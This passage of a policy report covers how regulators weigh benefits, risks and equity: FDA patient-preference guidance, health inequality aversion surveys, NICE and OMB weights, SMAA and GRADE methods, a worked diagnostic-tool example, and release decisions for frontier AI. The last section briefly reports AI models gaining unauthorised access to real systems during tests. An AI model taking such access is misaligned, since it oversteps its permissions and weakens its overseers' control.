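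The survey was one of the FDA's reasons for approving the Maestro implant. *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, by RTI, the research institute that ran the survey with the FDA, calls this the agency's first approval to consider evidence of patients' preferences. Ho and colleagues wrote that the FDA was also using the calculator to define the minimum effectiveness of new weight-loss devices. But in 2019 the FDA's *Consideration of Benefit-Risk Approaches for Weight-Loss Devices* proposed a grid that compares categories of weight loss with categories of side effects. The document lists patient preferences only among the additional considerations, so the measured rate of exchange had not become a fixed rule.

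### The guidance on patient preferences

FDA's *Patient Preference Information* (2016) first set out how companies could use patient preference studies. A study may support a device's approval if it shows that "a significant number of reasonable and well-informed patients" would accept the device's risks for its benefits. The guidance gives no percentage for "a significant number". Companies don't have to submit preference studies, and a device with a favourable study must still meet the legal tests of safety and effectiveness.

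A new version, FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, replaced it in March 2026. The advice now covers more kinds of decision, including 510(k) clearance, and remains voluntary. Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance* describes two real cases from the new text. In one, a study of 142 patients supported using a home dialysis machine without a caregiver present, because patients would accept the extra risk for easier access to treatment. In the other, parents' preferences helped set the main effectiveness target for a trial of ear tubes for children.

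Such cases are still rare. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process*, written under the 2016 guidance, reported five completed device decisions that had included preference evidence. It attributed the low number to uncertainty about how to design the studies and a lack of standards for choosing a method.

The wording of a question can change the answer. The 2016 guidance cites an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. More of them chose surgery when told that 90 percent of patients survived it than when told that 10 percent died. The FDA therefore recommends describing a risk both ways. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices* (2026) reports that people who complete a survey on their own should first go through a tutorial and a quiz. These steps should reduce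 misunderstanding, but if the two wordings still produce different answers, the steps can't show which answer is a person's true preference.

The FDA also warns against applying results to levels of risk that the survey did not cover. A survey that covered risks of up to 5 deaths in 10,000 can't show whether patients would accept 20 in 10,000.

The FDA wants studies to include patients across the full range of disease severity, because people's experience of a disease can affect how much risk they will take. It may also consider the views of carers and health professionals. Since the agency can approve a device for a subset of patients, it does not have to reduce everyone's views to one average. But in its guidance, the FDA tells companies to leave out features that are irrelevant to its decision, such as cost, so a typical study won't measure how much people care about access for those who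 can't pay.

### Adding inequality to the calculation

Health economists usually measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY and a year in poor health counts as less. Ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis adds up the QALYs regardless of who gets them. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis estimates the gains and losses of each social group, then compares the results using an explicit judgement about inequality.

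The economist Anthony Atkinson provided the most common formula for that judgement in 1970, originally for incomes. It calculates the equally distributed equivalent (EDE), the level of health that would be as good as the present unequal distribution if everyone had it:

EDE = [Σ fᵢHᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

Here fᵢ is a group's share of the population, Hᵢ is its expected number of healthy years, and ε is the degree of aversion to inequality. If ε is 0, the EDE is just the average. As ε rises, the result depends more and more on the group with the worst health. (At exactly 1, the formula needs a different form.)

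Suppose a poorer group has 62 healthy years and a richer group of equal size has 74. One programme would add 2 years for the richer group, and another would add 1 year for the poorer group.

| | Poorer group | Richer group | Average | EDE with ε = 10.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 62 | 74 | 68 | 65.4 |
| Programme 1 | 62 | 76 | 69 | 65.7 |
| Programme 2 | 63 | 74 | 68.5 | 66.3 |

Programme 1 produces more health in total, but Programme 2 has the higher EDE. In the first row, someone with this much aversion to inequality would accept 65.4 healthy years for everybody in place of an unequal average of 68. For that person, a small gain for the poorer group counts (74/62)^ε, or about 7, times as much as the same gain for the richer group. Programme 2 has the higher EDE whenever ε is above about 3.8, so a decision-maker wouldn't need the exact value of ε to choose between the two.

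### The English survey

The value of 10.95 comes from *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016). The study told members of the public that the poorest fifth of people in England could expect 62 healthy years and the richest fifth 74. Respondents watched an animated video explaining the different points of view, then made seven choices between two government programmes. Programme A always gave 7 more years to the rich and 3 to the poor. Programme B always gave 3 to the rich, but its gain for the poor started at 8 years and shrank with each question. The point where a person switched from B to A showed how much total health they would give up for a more equal result.

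The survey produced 244 usable sets of answers. About 82 percent of respondents would give up some total health to reduce inequality, and the median answer implied a weight of almost 7 on health gains for the poorest fifth. Views varied widely, however:

- 51 percent gave extra weight to the poor but would still accept a large enough gain for the rich in return.
- 27 percent cared so much about equality that they would accept a smaller gain for the poor to achieve it.
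- 16 percent favoured the rich even when this produced less health in total.
- 3 percent wanted only the largest total.

Most of the remaining few cared only about the health of the poor. More than a quarter of respondents therefore accepted levelling down. These respondents may have meant it, or been expressing general support for equality without working out how each answer would affect the poor.

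Robson and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.95 to 10.95. The estimate looks exact only because the questionnaire allowed just a few possible values, and the median stayed the same when they resampled the data. By the same formula, a person who switched to Programme A one question earlier would have an ε of about 5.4 and a weight of 2.6.

That difference can reverse a real decision. Robson and colleagues apply their result to two ways of reminding people in England to take a bowel cancer test. For each 100,000 people, reminders to everyone would gain 4,000 QALYs and reminders aimed at poorer areas would gain 3,850. The targeted reminders are better if ε is above 8. Targeting is better under the median answer, but reminding everyone is better under the answer of someone who switched one question earlier.

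### Surveys in other countries

*Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) repeated the survey with small changes. *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (Robson, Harlass and Brück, 2026) used the same type of trade-off with Dutch respondents. *Equity-Adjusted Net Health Benefit Tool*, an online calculator, gives the results of a Dutch survey from June 2025.

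| | People analysed | Would give up some total health | Median ε | Weight on gains for the worse-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 244 | 82% | 10.95 | 6.95 |
| United States | 440 of 965 | 66% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Netherlands | 472 of 1,101 | 89% | 5.36 | 2.6 |

In all three countries most people would trade some total health for equality, and the median weight is well above 1. This is fairly good evidence against treating inequality as irrelevant. But the Dutch median is below the threshold of 8 in the bowel cancer example, and the other two are above it. Even the American result isn't enough on its own to decide that case, because its 95 percent interval for ε, 4.5 to 9.7, includes the threshold.

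American respondents were also sharply divided, which the median does not show. About 33 percent favoured the rich and 41 percent were strict egalitarians, while only 8 percent gave the median answer. Some of this may reflect political polarisation, as Shimamoto and colleagues suggest. However, 65 percent of the people analysed chose the same programme in all seven questions, which is also the quickest way to finish. Counting only those who spent at least 15 minutes on the survey, excluding the video, lowers the median weight from 7.2 to 2.6. That group had only 104 people and may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that careful respondents might support a smaller weight. Another American survey, which screened out confused respondents much more strictly, did not find the same division.

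Shimamoto and colleagues also had to discard more than half of the responses, mostly because people switched back and forth between the programmes. Inconsistent answers don't imply any single weight, so dropping them is reasonable. But the published median then describes only the people who could manage a difficult task.

Method affects the results even more than country does. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* reviewed 15 British studies, of which 8 found aversion to inequality, 2 found none and 5 had mixed results. The implied weights ran from 1 to 66. People tend to show more aversion when the groups are labelled rich and poor than when the labels are neutral. They may think poor people with bad health deserve extra help because they are disadvantaged twice, or they may just be reacting to the word "poor".

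### Weights that officials adopted

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the English health service on which treatments to pay for. Since 2022 it has multiplied the QALYs from drugs for severe diseases by 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much healthy life patients lose to the disease under current treatment. The multiplier is 1.2 for a loss of 12 to 18 QALYs, or of 85 to 95 percent of the QALYs patients would otherwise have had, and 1.7 for a larger loss on either measure.

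A drug might cost £45,000 per QALY and treat patients who would have 20 QALYs left without the disease. If they lose 17.5 QALYs to the disease, the multiplier of 1.2 lowers the drug's adjusted cost to £37,500 per QALY, above the £30,000 limit that NICE used when it introduced the rule. If they lose 18, only half a QALY more, the multiplier is 1.7 and the adjusted cost is about £26,500, below the limit.

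NICE had evidence that the public cares about severity, but it set the size of the multipliers mainly to keep overall spending about the same as under the previous rule. That rule allowed up to about £50,000 per QALY for drugs for people near the end of life, and a multiplier of 1.7 on £30,000 gives £51,000. Continuity is a legitimate reason for a public body, since a higher multiplier would take money from other patients, but it doesn't show that the old amount of extra weight was right.

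In May 2025 NICE added instructions for companies that want to show how a treatment would affect different social groups. In its *Support document*, NICE prefers groups based on how deprived an area is, and says that companies should not apply inequality aversion weights to QALYs. According to a letter quoted in Healthcare Economist's *HTA Inequality* (2025), NICE does not think the evidence for such weights is robust enough. A committee can still consider how the effects are distributed in its judgement. By July 2026, NICE (2026) was monitoring how often companies submitted this evidence and how committees used it.

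NICE's caution about inequality weights is understandable, since published weights range from 1 to 66. But leaving them out values a QALY the same for the poorest fifth as for the richest, which most respondents in these surveys rejected. NICE also already applies a severity multiplier whose exact size did not come from measurement. It could be more consistent by asking companies to show the result under several inequality weights, without making any of them official.

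The American government briefly adopted a weight for income. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. Agencies could now choose to multiply each group's gains and losses by

(median income / group's income)^1.4

With OMB's exponent of 1.4, a dollar for someone with half the median income counts as $2.64, and a dollar for someone with twice the median income counts as 38 cents. OMB based the exponent on published estimates of how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, so it did come from measurement, but the estimates vary. A rule that brought $100 million to people on half the median income and cost people on the median income $250 million would pass with an exponent of 1.4 and fail with 1.3.

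The exponent also measures how useful money is to people, which is a different question from how much society should care about inequality. Someone with no special concern for fairness could accept the weights because a dollar does more good for a poor person. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version. The estimates behind the 1.4 had not changed, but the new administration did not want agencies to use the weight.

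The income exponent came from measurement, and the severity multipliers came largely from earlier policy. Elected officials or their appointees decided whether anyone would use them. None of these numbers is known to have come from open bargaining between interest groups.

### What a survey can settle

Measurement can rule out extreme weights, which is sometimes enough to make the decision. In the earlier sepsis example, version C was better than version A if a missed minority patient counted for more than 1.8 majority patients. The median weights from England, the United States and the Netherlands are all higher than that. If the minority's lifetime health were as far behind as that of the poorest fifth, these surveys would support C, and no one would have to choose between 2.6 and 7.2. The two British studies that found no aversion to inequality would still support A, but they are a small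 part of the evidence.

A weight is riskier to apply outside the setting in which researchers measured it. *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes* (Cropper, Krupnick and Raich, 2016) found more aversion to inequality in health risks than in income. *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* describes a Spanish survey that found the opposite, and reports that estimates of aversion to income inequality are close to zero in some types of experiment and much larger in others. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* found that people preferred to concentrate very large health benefits on a few patients, a preference that no single measure of inequality aversion can represent. A regulator could not simply apply a weight from the bowel cancer example to errors in an oximeter.

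A regulator also has to decide how to combine people's answers. Researchers use the median because anyone who cares only about the worst-off has an infinite parameter, which makes the mean useless. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers, but in a population as divided as the American sample it can be a compromise that few people support. It also gives a small minority little influence over a weight that may affect them most.

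Finally, a popular weight can be unjust. If a survey found that most people valued a minority's health at half the value of everyone else's, a regulator would still have no good reason to accept worse care for that minority. Patients' preferences about how much risk to take for their own benefit have more authority, because the patients will live with the result. On questions of justice, respondents judge what others are owed, and those who would lose may be too few to change the median response.

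## Setting a threshold without exact weights, worked through

The survey results favoured one sepsis alert over another without anyone choosing an exact weight. Several methods extend this approach to decisions with more options or less certain evidence.

### Options that win at every reasonable weight

We can choose between two products without weights if one dominates the other, meaning that it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. None of the three products from the start of the report dominates another. X scores 9, 9 and 4 on safety, efficacy and justice, Y scores 7, 7 and 7, and Z scores 10, 5 and 8.

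Partial agreement about the weights can settle the choice. Suppose the members of a committee agree only that efficacy should get less than a fifth of the total weight. Z then has the highest total score however they divide the rest between safety and justice. The weights the members consider reasonable are called admissible, and Z dominates the other options over that range.

People often find it easier to compare familiar products than to state weights. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) describes how to turn such comparisons into limits on the weights. If X and Z were older products and the committee was sure that Z was better, it could rule out every set of weights that ranks X above Z.

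### Measuring the share of weights that favours each option

When no product ranks first under every admissible set of weights, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) measures how often each one does. A computer draws a random set of admissible weights and draws each product's performance from the range its trial data allow. It then ranks the products, and repeats this thousands of times. A product's acceptability is the share of draws in which it ranks first.

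If the scores for X, Y and Z are exact and all weights are equally likely, Z comes first in about 57 percent of draws, X in 38 percent and Y in 4 percent. Y is the only one that passes a floor of 6 on every criterion, but it rarely comes first because SMAA is still a weighted rule.

Tervonen, Hillege and colleagues (2010), in *A state-of-the-art multi-criteria model for drug benefit-risk analysis*, applied the method to four antidepressants. They compared the drugs on one benefit, the share of patients who responded to treatment, and five side effects: diarrhoea, dizziness, headache, insomnia and nausea. The data came from a published analysis pooling many studies. The computer made 10,000 draws, enough to estimate each share to within about 1 percentage point.

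They asked an expert on antidepressants to put the six criteria in order of importance, without giving any numbers. For mild depression she put diarrhoea first and efficacy last. For severe depression she moved efficacy to the top and left the rest in the same order. This one change had a large effect on two of the drugs:

| Drug | Comes first, mild depression | Comes first, severe depression |
|---|---|---|
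| Fluoxetine | 30% | 1% |
| Venlafaxine | 21% | 40% |

Paroxetine did fairly well in both cases, so a doctor could have preferred it without deciding how much efficacy matters. The model also gave the average weights at which each drug came first, which describe the typical priorities of someone who favours that drug. For example, someone who favours paroxetine probably cares a lot about avoiding nausea. But the clinical data were so uncertain that even at the average weights that favoured fluoxetine, it came first in only 48 percent of draws, and more agreement about values would not have reduced that uncertainty.

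The team's later journal article, *A stochastic multicriteria model for evidence-based decision making* (Tervonen, van Valkenhoef and colleagues, 2011), compared fluoxetine and venlafaxine with a placebo on treatment response and three side effects, and again found clear trade-offs. *Multicriteria benefit-risk assessment using network meta-analysis* (van Valkenhoef, Tervonen and colleagues, 2012) used evidence from a network of trials, but the choice between four antidepressants was still difficult and highly uncertain.

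### What a high share can hide

IMI PROTECT, a European research project on drug safety, used SMAA to compare three weight-loss drugs and a placebo. Its *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)* reports that sibutramine came first in 74 percent of draws with no information about the weights, in 82 percent when the team gave either a range for each weight or only the order of the weights, and in 83 percent with fixed weights. Rimonabant came second under all four approaches. These rankings held even though the team's assumptions contradicted each other. For example, the team ranked stomach and bowel problems as the least important of five criteria but gave them the second-highest fixed weight.

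Both leading drugs turned out to be too dangerous. Rimonabant left the European market in January 2009 because of psychiatric side effects, including suicide. Europe suspended sibutramine a year later, after a large trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. The share of weights that favours a drug does not reflect harms that are missing from the data or understated in it.

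E, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who work for Sanofi, the maker of rimonabant, tried eight methods on the drug in *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making*. They liked SMAA because it handles uncertain data and doesn't need exact weights, but warned that it may work poorly with many criteria. In their fixed-weight model, small changes to the regulators' and doctors' weights could reverse the choice between rimonabant and a placebo. The "layman" weights favoured rimonabant more steadily, but they came from statisticians standing in for the public.

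When all weights are treated as equally likely, the average weight on efficacy depends on how the modeller divides up the criteria. With one benefit and five side effects, efficacy gets a sixth of the total weight on average, and more than half in only about 3 percent of draws. If the modeller combined the side effects into one criterion, efficacy would get half on average. That choice could change which drug ranks first without any change in the evidence or in anyone's values.

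SMAA also has the problem that a weight means little without its scale, which *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) describes for weighted averages in general. E and colleagues' SMAA model took its scales from the 95 percent confidence intervals in the data. A smaller trial gives a wider interval and so a longer scale, which is bad for a safety assessment because each injury then counts for less at a given weight.

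Saint-Hilary, Robert and colleagues (2018), in *A novel measure of drug benefit–risk assessment based on Scale Loss Score*, object to adding scores linearly because the total could favour a drug with no benefit or an extreme risk. Setting a minimum benefit and a maximum harm would prevent this, and the analyst could then run SMAA on the drugs that meet both limits.

Users can also read too much into a first-place ranking. *Efficacy and safety of neoadjuvant chemotherapy regimens for triple-negative breast cancer* names one type of treatment as the best choice, although that treatment ranked first in only 34 percent of draws. It ranked first more often than any other treatment, but a different one ranked first about two-thirds of the time.

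### Structured judgement without weights

Many health bodies use a checklist and a discussion instead. GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence and making recommendations, has more than 100 users, including the World Health Organization (WHO). Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues (2016), in *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks*, set out its procedure for panels. A panel records a judgement, and the evidence for it, on questions such as these:

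- How large are the benefits and harms, and how certain is the evidence?
- How much do patients value each outcome, and do the benefits outweigh the harms?
- What would the treatment cost, and is it acceptable and feasible?
- What would happen to health equity?

The equity question appears whenever a panel takes the point of view of a whole population. The panel can also make separate judgements for different groups, preferably named in advance. There is no formula for combining the answers.

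Alonso-Coello and colleagues illustrate this with an adapted WHO recommendation on bedaquiline, a drug for tuberculosis that resists the usual medicines. The drug seemed to clear the bacteria from more patients, but about 10 more in every 100 died, with an interval from 0 to 89. The panel could not agree whether the benefits outweighed the harms, so it held a vote, in which 10 members said yes, 4 said no and 2 abstained. It then suggested the drug only for adults with few other options, for at most six months, with heart monitoring. To defend approval for everyone, the members would have had to weigh the benefits against the harms very precisely, but the case was much clearer for patients who had run out of good alternatives.

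GRADE's written guidance on equity is thorough. In *GRADE Equity Guidelines 4*, Pottie, Welch and colleagues (2017) advise panels to consider equity on its own and under every other question. In Australia, for example, a survey found that Indigenous people in rural communities valued extra time at home over longer survival, so the kidney guidelines suggested offering them a later start to dialysis. The right weight for an outcome can therefore differ between groups, and using one weight for everybody can itself be unfair.

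Panels often have little evidence on equity. *Over half of the WHO guidelines published from 2014 to 2019 explicitly* (Dewidar, Tsang and colleagues, 2020) examined 332 WHO recommendations that used the framework. Research evidence supported the equity judgement in 28 percent of them. Only 1 percent considered whether the relative effect of a treatment differed between disadvantaged groups and others. The most common judgement was that equity had "probably increased". *Core GRADE 7* (2025), a simplified version of the framework, lists equity among the secondary considerations, though it says these matter most from a population's point of view.

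GRADE has also become more numerical. *GRADE Guidance* (2025) describes how panels can set thresholds for calling an effect trivial, small, moderate or large, either by a formula that uses the value of the outcome or by surveying decision-makers. This makes it easier to check whether an effect is "large", but panels must again justify a number.

### A diagnostic tool and two groups

A hypothetical hospital can combine GRADE's separate judgements for each group with a range of weights. It sees 10,000 patients a year who might have a certain disease, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. In both groups 5 percent have the disease. At present its doctors find 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 4 percent of healthy patients. In a trial, an AI tool found more cases but also caused more false alarms, especially in group B:

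| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Healthy patients | 7,600 | 1,900 | 9,500 |
| Share of cases found | 70% → 85% | 70% → 72% | 70% → 82.4% |
| False alarms among healthy patients | 4% → 5% | 4% → 9% | 4% → 5.8% |
| Extra cases found | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Extra false alarms | 76 | 95 | 171 |

Let *w* be the harm of one false alarm relative to one missed case. If *w* is 0.1, ten false alarms are as bad as one missed case. The tool's net benefit, measured in missed cases avoided, is

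net benefit = extra cases found − *w* × extra false alarms

For the whole hospital this is 62 − 171*w*, which is positive if *w* is below about 0.36. In group A it is 60 − 76*w*, positive below 0.79. In group B it is 2 − 95*w*, positive only below 0.021.

Suppose doctors and patients agreed before the trial that a missed case is as bad as somewhere between 5 and 33 false alarms, which means *w* lies between 0.03 and 0.2. They might have reached this range with a survey method like the one in *A simulated maximum likelihood procedure for analyzing imprecise trade‐off thresholds*.

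| Who gets the tool | Net benefit at *w* = 0.03 | Net benefit at *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 56.9 | 27.8 |
| Group A only | 57.7 | 44.8 |
| Group B only | −0.9 | −17.0 |

At every admissible weight, the tool makes group B worse off, and using it only in group A does more good than using it for everyone. The hospital can therefore restrict the tool to group A without deciding whether *w* is 0.05 or 0.15. If it looked only at the average, it would approve the tool for everyone, which is still better than having no tool.

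This satisfies a modest justice requirement, that the tool leave neither group worse off than it is now. The hospital doesn't have to trade justice against total benefit, because the restriction improves both.

Suppose the agreed range is 0.01 to 0.05. Group A still benefits at every weight, but group B gains at 0.01 and loses at 0.05. An analyst might use SMAA and treat every value of *w* in the range as equally likely, in which case group B gains in 28 percent of draws. Another analyst might ask how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. The same range then runs from 20 to 100, and if every number in it is equally likely, group B gains in 66 percent of draws. Neither version is more neutral, so the share of draws shouldn't decide the matter. It is more useful to tell the hospital that group B gains only if one missed case is worse than about 48 false alarms, and let people debate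 whether it is.

### What the hospital still has to choose

The decision depends less on the chosen range than it seems to. Using the tool only in group A is best for any *w* between 0.021 and 0.79, so a critic would have to defend a weight outside those limits to justify a different choice. *On the Monte Carlo weights in multiple criteria decision analysis* recommends a similar check, which is to find the smallest change in the weights that would make another option the best.

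The upper limit is far from the agreed range, but the lower limit is close to it. If the tool had found 3 extra cases in group B instead of 2, the break-even weight would have been 0.032, and the result would have depended on the weight. That is a difference of one patient, and sampling error in such a small group could easily be larger.

The choice of groups matters as much. Suppose that among older patients in group B the tool finds 6 more cases and causes 20 more false alarms, while among younger patients it finds 4 fewer cases and causes 75 more false alarms. The totals for group B are the same as before. But the older patients benefit at every weight from 0.03 to 0.2, and banning the tool for the whole group would take that benefit away. Testing more groups would reveal such differences, but would also produce more false findings.

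The hospital must also choose a baseline. So far the comparison has been with doctors who find 70 percent of cases. If group B's clinics had no doctors available to look for the disease, the tool would find 72 cases that everyone would otherwise miss, and it would raise 171 false alarms. It would then help at any *w* below 0.42, and the hospital should use it in group B as well.

When the answer changes with the weight, as it does for group B over the range of 0.01 to 0.05, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Group B goes without the tool for now if the developer must show a benefit at every weight in that range, and gets it if the hospital must show harm at every one. It makes sense to put the burden on the developer here, because the existing service already works equally well in both groups and waiting would mean at most about one more missed case a year in group B.

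Finally, the hospital was lucky that it could switch the tool off for one group. If it had to use the tool for everyone or for nobody, group A would gain 44.8 at *w* = 0.2 and group B would lose 17. Approval would be right only if a loss in group B counted for less than about 2.6 times as much as an equal gain in group A. The median weights in the surveys from three countries ranged from 2.6 to 7.2, so the hospital would again have to argue about an exact weight.

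### Two objections

One objection is that restricting the tool to group A increases inequality. Doctors now find 70 percent of cases in both groups. The gap in detection would be 13 percentage points if everyone got the tool and 15 if only group A did. However, the restriction would shrink the difference in false alarm rates from 4 points to 1. Using the tool in group B would find 2 more cases but produce 95 false alarms, which by the agreed weights would do that group's patients more harm than good. Refusing the tool to everyone would remove the detection gap only by levelling down, because doctors would miss 60 cases in group A that the tool would have helped them find.

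The objection gets stronger over time. Once the hospital has bought a tool that works for 80 percent of its patients, the developer has less reason to fix it for the others, just as Gilead had less reason to study Descovy in women after the FDA approved it without them. Restricting the tool to certain groups can also stigmatise people, and may be illegal if the groups are racial. The hospital should at least look for a direct cause of the difference in performance. If group B's scans come from older machines, for example, it could restrict the tool by machine, or replace the machines.

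Another objection is that people can choose a range to get the answer they want. Someone who wanted to sell the tool to everyone could propose 0.005 to 0.02, because group B would pass at every weight in that range. An opponent could propose a range so wide that nothing passes, since even group A is worse off at a *w* of 1.

This is a serious problem, but an exact weight is at least as easy to manipulate. The hospital can reduce the risk by fixing the range before anyone sees the results, asking people with no stake in the product, and publishing the break-even weights. A sceptical reader can then compare those weights with their own range instead of the official one.

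### Staged release with stopping rules

A hospital that can't yet decide about group B can release the tool in stages, as the bedaquiline panel did when it limited the drug to certain patients and promised to review its advice by 2015. In 2018, with much more data, WHO moved bedaquiline into its top group of drugs for resistant tuberculosis. The initial restriction limited the number of people at risk and did not prevent wider use later.

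In the diagnostic case, the hospital could use the tool in group A and run it silently in group B, where doctors would not see its output. It would follow patients long enough to learn who had the disease. Its stopping rules can come straight from the agreed range of 0.03 to 0.2:

| Extra false alarms for each extra case found | What the range implies | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | The tool helps at every admissible weight | Use it |
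| 5 to 33 | The answer depends on the weight | Collect more data until a fixed date |
| More than 33, or no extra cases | The tool harms at every admissible weight | Stop, or keep it switched off |

In the trial, the figure was about 1.3 in group A and 48 in group B. If the developer improved the tool so that it found 80 percent of cases in group B with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, group B's figure would fall to 1.9 and the hospital could extend the tool to everyone.

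Staged release is a good answer to the worry that a restriction will become permanent, but only if the hospital sets a date and gives someone the power to enforce it. The hospital should also require a minimum number of cases before acting, since results from a small group will be erratic in the first few months. And it must decide in advance what happens if the figure is still between 5 and 33 on that date, because otherwise it will only have postponed the question of burden of proof.

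### Catastrophes with unknown probabilities

The method works much worse for a frontier AI model that might cause a disaster. Suppose releasing a model would save 1,000 lives a year but might lead to a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. The release is worthwhile if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. If experts' estimates range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths range from 10 to 10,000 a year, so neither releasing the model nor withholding it is better across the whole range.

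Counting the share of estimates that favour release doesn't help, because the share depends on the distribution we assume. It is about 10 percent if every probability in the range is equally likely, and 67 percent if each tenfold step is equally likely. The diagnostic tool had the same problem in group B, but a mistake there would have meant a few missed cases.

Stopping rules are weaker too, because they rely on counting harms while they are still small. Even if the yearly chance of catastrophe were as high as 1 in 1,000, a developer would have a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding one in the first year, so a first year without one would be almost no evidence of safety. Near misses are more informative. For example, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. But a developer can't recall a model once it has published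 the weights or someone has stolen them, so a warning may come too late to act on.

Early stages still help with the model's ordinary harms, like bad medical advice or unequal performance between languages, which a developer can count and correct. For catastrophic harms, narrowing the range of probabilities would help more than narrowing the range of weights. Until someone narrows the probabilities, the decision depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. Requiring the developer to show that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 would block this release, while requiring a regulator to show that it is above that level would allow it.
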